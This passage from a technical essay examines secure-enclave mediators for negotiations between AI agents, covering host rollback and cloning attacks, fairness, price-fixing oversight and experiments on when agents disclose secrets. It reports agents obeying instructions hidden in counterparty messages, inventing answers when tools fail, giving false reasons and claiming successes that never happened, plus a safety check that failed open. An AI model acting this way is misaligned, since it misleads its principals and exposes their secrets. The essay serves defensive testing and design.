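Suppose the mediator stores the buyer's limit of 96 so that it can recover from a crash, and the host is working with the seller. The seller's agent enters 1, as in the earlier trick, and the host delivers the price only to the seller, who works out the buyer's limit from it. The host then restores the mediator to its state before the seller's entry. The seller enters 96, both sides receive a price of 96, and the seller takes all 32 units of gain. The rule that deals are binding does not help, because the buyer never learns of the first deal.

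A hardware counter that can only go up prevents this. The program advances the counter with every new state and stores the number alongside it, so an older copy no longer matches. But the host can run two copies of the enclave at once, both starting from the latest state. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposed systems based on Intel's SGX and found that roughly 20% were vulnerable to this kind of cloning, including some whose counters protected them against restarts.

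Enclaves on different machines can track one another's latest state, but *No Forking Way* (2023) points out that an attacker may be able to clone the whole group during startup. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) concludes that, without extra hardware, no protocol can both recover seamlessly from crashes and prevent restarts from old states. It proposes that clients keep some of the history themselves so that they can at least detect such restarts.

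In the price negotiation, the principals can do without crash recovery. If the mediator keeps both numbers and the session key only in memory, a restart erases them, and the agents have to submit their numbers again. The buyer's agent can then count the runs itself and refuse a second one.

This solution fails when the owner of the secret is not there to count. Pass and colleagues consider a hospital that leaves a database on a server to answer analysts' questions until a privacy budget runs out. They prove that an attested processor can enforce such a budget, which obfuscated software cannot do even with the help of stateless hardware. But in their model the enclave's memory persists between queries. On a real machine, a host that restores an old state also restores the budget. The hospital would need protection against restarts and cloning, or would have to approve each batch of queries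 itself.

### Cutting the run after one side has its result

A host can also side with the buyer and withhold the seller's copy of the result. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if either everyone receives the result or nobody does. Pass and colleagues worked out under what conditions attested processors make fairness possible for two parties.

| Hardware | Is fairness possible? |
|---|---|
| Enclaves without trusted clocks | Not in general |
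| One party has an enclave with a trusted clock | Not in general, but it is for some tasks, such as tossing a coin |
| Both parties have enclaves with trusted clocks | Yes, for any function, though one side may wait up to twice as long |

When both parties have such an enclave, the protocol works as follows:

1. Each party gives its input to its own enclave. The two enclaves exchange the inputs over an encrypted channel and calculate the result, but do not yet show it to their owners.
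2. Each enclave sets a timer to release the result after 2^λ rounds, where λ is large enough to make the wait hopelessly long.
3. The enclaves take turns sending acknowledgements. Each time an enclave receives one, it halves its own waiting time.
4. After λ turns, both enclaves release the result.

If the buyer cuts the connection when its own enclave is due to release the price in round 64, the seller's enclave will release it by round 128. Cutting the connection near the start gains the buyer nothing, since it too would face a hopelessly long wait.

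The impossibility result comes from an argument about two people exchanging signatures on a contract. Suppose they have a fair protocol, and the person due to send the last message stops before sending it. If that person already has the other's signature, fairness requires that the other person can get theirs too, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message until none remain. The two would then have each other's signatures without communicating, which is impossible. When both have enclaves with clocks, the argument fails because each message removed can lengthen the wait, until it becomes impractically long. A person without an enclave can skip the wait by simulating the rest of their own program at once.

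A coin toss avoids the problem. One party's enclave tosses a coin, sends the result to the other party in round 3, and shows it to the enclave's owner only in round 4. The owner can block the message, but only before learning the result. If no message arrives, the other party tosses its own coin.

A shared mediator whose host sides with the buyer is like the case where only one party has an enclave, so the principals should not expect the hardware to ensure fairness. Even two enclaves may not be enough in practice. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) states that enclaves lack a trusted source of time and that an attacker can easily manipulate the system clock. A buyer who could speed up its own enclave's clock would see the price long before the seller.

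Another approach uses a public bulletin board, such as a blockchain. In outline, the result stays locked until a release message appears on the board, which lets everyone unlock it. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can achieve fairness even when most participants are dishonest. But *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) explains that such proposals require every participant to be able to read and write to the board.

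The order of events matters when the result is an exchange. For example, a host on the buyer's side could deliver an invention and block the payment, so the mediator should confirm that the money has reached an independent escrow account before releasing the invention. The buyer then needs a way to recover the money if the invention never arrives.

### Deleting secrets and keeping evidence

Under an NDAI agreement, the mediator deletes the session when talks fail. Suppose the buyer launches a similar product a year later. The seller suspects the buyer's agent leaked the invention, while the buyer insists its own engineers came up with it. Neither side can prove what happened in the session if the mediator erased everything, but a full record would contain the invention, which a thief could steal or a court could order disclosed.

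Even a short record reveals some information. Pass and colleagues observe that a participant can use an attestation to prove to outsiders that somebody else took part. Even an anonymous attestation may prove that some owner of a genuine processor took part. A signed statement that two named firms reached no deal could therefore reveal merger talks that both wanted to keep secret.

The mediator could keep only salted hashes of what each side submitted, while each side keeps its own documents and salts. The seller could then prove that the invention was in the session, but not that the buyer's agent leaked it, because no record of the conversation would remain. An honest buyer would find it just as hard to prove that nothing leaked.

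To preserve evidence for a dispute over an invention, the mediator could encrypt the whole conversation and split the key among the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. If opening it requires all three shares, a guilty buyer can make the evidence unreadable by destroying its share. If any two shares are enough, the buyer cannot do this alone, but the buyer and the arbitrator could read about the invention without the seller. Deletion also becomes harder, since the conversation remains readable until two of the three have destroyed their shares.

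The principals have to decide before the session which records to keep if the negotiation fails, because afterwards one of them may prefer that no evidence exists. Deleting everything is reasonable after a failed price negotiation, since there is little to dispute. The seller of an invention, however, has good reason to insist on keeping at least the hashes.

### When the principals agree to harm somebody else

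These arrangements protect the principals from each other and from the host, but they don't protect people outside the deal. Suppose two landlords would each charge 1,500 a month if they competed. They submit their current leases to a mediator, which recommends 1,700 to both. Neither landlord sees the other's leases, the mediator verifies that the leases are genuine, and both landlords approved the program. The guarantees hold for the landlords, but tenants pay 200 a month more than they would if the landlords competed.

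Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and warn that a flow's designers may have different ideals from its users. Their definition of flow governance covers everyone with standing over the information, but it does not settle whether tenants have standing over their landlords' leases.

A US case concerned pooled data of this kind. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' nonpublic information to set rents, and that some of its features limited price cuts and aligned competitors' prices. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage must:

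- stop using competitors' nonpublic information when its software determines rents;
- train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old;
- remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned prices;
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) gives the monitor's term as three years and calls the case one of the first over coordination through software. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported in May 2026 that a court had approved the settlement, although its summary calls the approval preliminary.

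The first of these terms restricts how the software uses competitors' data, whether or not any landlord sees it. Moving the software into an enclave would therefore not satisfy that term.

### Outside oversight

Firms fixing prices have good reason to approve the program, keep their vetoes and delete the records, and a secure enclave would make their agreement harder to discover. Someone outside the firms who represents the people affected therefore needs the power to object.

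The objection is that an overseer who can read every session has the same role as the trusted lawyer, which brings back the recursive oversight problem. A seller who expected a regulator to see its invention might also go back to disclosing nothing, even in deals that harm nobody.

Trask and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor could run targeted tests on a flow and learn only the results. To check for price fixing, the auditor may not need any real data. It could give the mediator made-up leases, raise one landlord's current rent from 1,500 to 1,600, and see whether the recommendation to the other landlord changes. Under the RealPage terms, it should not. The enclave's measurement would show whether the landlords are using the program the auditor tested.

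Such tests find only what somebody thought to look for, and a language model may treat real leases differently from made-up ones. An investigator who suspects this will need the contents of real sessions. A court could order the principals to hand over their own copies of what they submitted and received, without giving anyone standing access to the mediator. Outsiders would then have a say over the code before it runs, and would see secrets only when a court found good reason.

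This still leaves firms that run a mediator in secret. Rules inside the enclave cannot stop them, because the firms write those rules. Authorities would have to find them in the usual ways, such as through informants or by noticing rents that rise together without explanation.

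## Testing whether AI agents act on the guarantees

A mediator helps only if the agents rely on it when it is sound and withhold information when it isn't. A language model cannot detect whether it runs in an enclave, because it performs the same calculation on any machine. It can judge only from its context, meaning the prompt, the messages and the results of any tools it calls. An inventor's agent loses a deal if it ignores a sound guarantee and withholds the details that would have closed it, and it gives the invention away if it believes a false guarantee.

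### Four kinds of evidence

Bottazzi and Park tested for both errors in March 2026. They used the setting of an NDAI agreement, in which the enclave deletes everything if talks fail. Ten language models took the part of the inventor's agent, and a fixed message from the buyer's agent asked each one for the full technical details. The model then wrote a single reply. Its prompt summarised the theory behind NDAI agreements and told it to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. Only the evidence about its surroundings varied:

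1. The prompt said that the agent was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak.
2. The prompt said that the agent was in an enclave, but offered no evidence.
3. The prompt made the same claim and told the agent to call an attestation tool, which reported a pass.
4. The prompt was the same as in condition 3, but the tool reported a failure.

With ten inventions and five runs of each combination, there were 2,000 runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each reply with a list of the invention's secret details, such as exact thresholds and named algorithms, and scored disclosure from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

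Mean disclosure was 0.303 when the prompt said there was no enclave, 0.445 when it claimed there was one without evidence, 0.468 when an attestation passed and 0.091 when it failed. The unsupported claim raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023. Bottazzi and Park give the drop from a passing attestation (condition 3) to a failing one (condition 4) as 0.354, but it is 0.377. Their figure is the drop from the unsupported claim (condition 2) to the failing attestation.

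The small average effect of a pass conceals large effects in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed 0.403 more after a pass than on the bare claim, while GPT-4o disclosed 0.531 less. To compare models, Bottazzi and Park define an index of how much a model relies on the attestation rather than the claim. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are a model's mean disclosure in the first three conditions,

`index = (d₃ − d₂) / (|d₂ − d₁| + |d₃ − d₂|)`

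The index is 1 if only the attestation raised disclosure, 0 if only the claim had an effect, and negative if a pass reduced disclosure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the claim added 0.053 and the pass added 0.403, so the index is 0.403 / (0.053 + 0.403), or 0.88.

| Model | No enclave | Bare claim | Pass | Fail | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 | 0.88 |
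| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 | −0.81 |

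The index is a ratio, so it can mislead anyone choosing a model. Grok 3 has the highest value but disclosed little even after a pass. GPT-5.2 disclosed nearly everything after a pass, but it would have disclosed almost as much on an unsupported claim.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect signs of danger but cannot reliably verify safety. The first claim overstates GPT-5.2's reliability, since the model still disclosed 0.437 after a failed attestation. GPT-4o disclosed 0.629 when explicitly told in its prompt that there was no enclave.

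### The Diplomacy trial

The experiment grew out of a puzzling result with Diplomacy, a board game in which players win by negotiating alliances and sometimes betraying them. Bottazzi and Park had language models play it with ordinary negotiation and with NDAI-style confidential negotiation. They expected confidentiality to produce more alliances, but with it the models formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

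The researchers suspected that the agents did not realise they were protected, but this is only a hypothesis. The agents may equally have found the extra procedure awkward, or seen little value in confidentiality when an ally could still betray them. The trial is also very preliminary, and the few sentences describing it give neither the number of games nor the size of the difference.

### What disclosure reveals about belief

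In the main experiment, the comparison between a bare claim and a pass is confounded because the passing condition also added a tool and an instruction to use it. GPT-4o disclosed nothing in at least half of its runs after a pass, perhaps because it mishandled the extra step or because the instruction drew its attention to security. Conditions 3 and 4 provide a cleaner comparison because they differ only in what the tool reported. All ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure. Adding a condition in which the tool returns something irrelevant would help explain the negative indices.

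The attestations were also simulated. No agent ran in an enclave, and the tool returned a few lines of text stating that the checks had succeeded. Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't matter, because a model in a real enclave would also have only its context to rely on. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it undermines the idea that an agent should verify its own surroundings, because a dishonest host that controls the agent's tools can make them return a pass. A model that gives such a result no more weight than an unsupported claim may be reasoning well.

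Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of belief, because instructions affect it strongly. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, had newer models allocate work for four employees in a simulated company. Two employees had told colleagues in private that they would not work with a third. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of the agents running on open-weight models disclosed this. A general instruction to keep confidences reduced the figure to 29%, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 1%, although the workplace's security had not changed.

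Asking a model what it believes is no more reliable. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew its explanation of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, saying it should not have inferred a model's beliefs from the model's own account of them.

How much an agent should disclose is an assumption too. In Stephenson and colleagues' economic model, a rational inventor discloses everything to a secure enclave. But the prompt also told the agents that real enclaves are imperfect, and an experienced negotiator might hold something back from a first reply regardless. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.250 after a pass could therefore reflect sensible caution. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, so a second judge from another developer would make the scores more convincing.

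There appears to be no published replication, and developers have since released stronger models than these ten. The results are a good reason to test an agent before using it, but they don't reliably predict how a current model will behave.

### Letting ordinary software release the secret

A principal can avoid relying on its agent's judgement by withholding the secret from the agent until an ordinary program has checked the attestation. This matters because some agents reveal secrets easily. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models negotiated for a simulated principal and revealed the principal's reservation price in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In the same benchmark, a simple rule-based agent normally captured 70% of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence revealing the agent's limit, it captured none, because the simulated counterparty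 offered exactly that limit and refused to move.

In the price negotiation, the releasing program would run on the buyer's own machine and hold the 96. It would check the signature, measurement, nonce and encryption key, then send the number straight to the mediator, so the buyer's agent wouldn't need to know it. An agent that has to discuss an invention needs to read about it, so the program would send the documents to the agent inside the enclave after the same checks. If the host is lying, the program would withhold the documents, and the agent couldn't reveal them.

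The program must enforce this rule, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that are supposed to follow a written policy but use tools that accept any well-formed command. If an agent cancels a non-refundable booking because of a customer's unverified claim, the cancellation goes through without an error.

The program must also refuse when something goes wrong. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional safety check in Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI. The check asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. The surrounding code allowed the action if the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request failed. Five of the six paths through the code allowed the action. Two later safeguards would have stopped the action after an error, but the code had already turned the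 error into an approval.

### Telling the agent the verdict

The agent still needs to know that it is protected, or it may be too guarded to close a deal. The program should tell it in a fixed form that neither the agent nor the counterparty can alter, such as

`attestation: PASS; program: approved; session: 4812; disclose: all technical details`

The last field records the principal's decision about how much to disclose, so the agent does not have to infer this from the state of the hardware. The results of Taraz and colleagues suggest that this decision will influence the agent more than the attestation does.

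The message must report the outcome of the check. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, built a chat interface to a system that proves statistical results about private medical data. Their code added a label to every reply, but the label that marked a reply as backed by the proof system meant only that the model had used a tool. In 252 cases, a request went to the wrong server and failed, and the reply still carried that label. Their verification tool was safer because it did not guess a missing setting, and it gave no false passes in 24 calls under the same conditions.

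Agents can also lose the verdict, because they often work from summaries of earlier messages. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what happens when a summary drops the word "unverified" from a claim that somebody has authorised an action. One model's approval of risky actions rose from 9% to 98%, the same rate as for claims marked as verified. Telling the models to reject unverified claims helped some of them but made others refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. The releasing program could do this by adding the current verdict to the agent's context before every reply.

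### Tests to run before use

The principals should try the whole arrangement with made-up secrets before they entrust it with real ones. The table sets out the main cases.

| Evidence supplied | What should happen | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A valid attestation | The program releases the secret, and the agent discloses what the verdict allows | The agent's messages lack the details that the buyer needs, and deals fail |
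| A wrong measurement, an old nonce, a bad signature or debugging switched on, tried one at a time | The program keeps the secret, and the agent says that it cannot proceed | Part of the secret appears in outgoing data |
| No attestation, an error message, or an attestation with a field missing | The same as for a failed attestation | The program releases the secret by default, or the agent reports a pass that never happened |
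| A claim or a forged verdict in the counterparty's message | The program and the agent both ignore it | The agent repeats the claim as fact or starts to disclose |
| A pass from an earlier session, but none for this one | The program demands a new attestation | The agent cites the old pass |

The incomplete attestation is worth including because agents handle partial information worse than they handle a plain refusal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools that four agents were using. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents gave a made-up or wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs. When the system denied them permission, they did so in 15% of runs and admitted failure or gave no answer in 78%. Telling agents not to invent values did not help with partial data, since an agent that hasn't detected a gap won't detect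 that it is inventing values to fill it.

The last two rows also reflect observed failures. Liu's agents obeyed an instruction hidden in the counterparty's message between 5% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Shanto and Ramanan found seven replies in which a model reported success without calling any tool, all in conversations that contained earlier successes.

If the releasing program works, the agent never holds a secret on an unsafe machine, so these tests won't show what it would do with a secret there. The principals should run each test twice, once with the program on and once with it off and a made-up secret already in the agent's context. The second run shows how much damage a fault in the program would cause.

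A made-up invention also makes it possible to measure disclosure in a real enclave, where nobody outside can read the conversation. Bottazzi and Park left this problem open. A test version of the mediator can keep the transcript, because nothing in it is secret. If the invention contains distinctive numbers and names, an ordinary text search will find most leaks. Results from Kaynar and colleagues support this kind of check: two model judges agreed in only 67% of runs when classifying an agent's behaviour, but in 94% when comparing its answer with a known correct one. A search misses paraphrases, so somebody should also read a sample of the transcripts. They should look for lies as well as leaks, because in the study by Taraz and colleagues, 107 of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to act on the private preference gave false or misleading reasons.

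If an agent leaks nothing in 50 independent runs, its true leak rate could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a leak. The principals need to repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the releasing program changes.

They can be more lenient with an agent that fails only the first test, because it will lose them some deals by saying too little but won't give away the invention.
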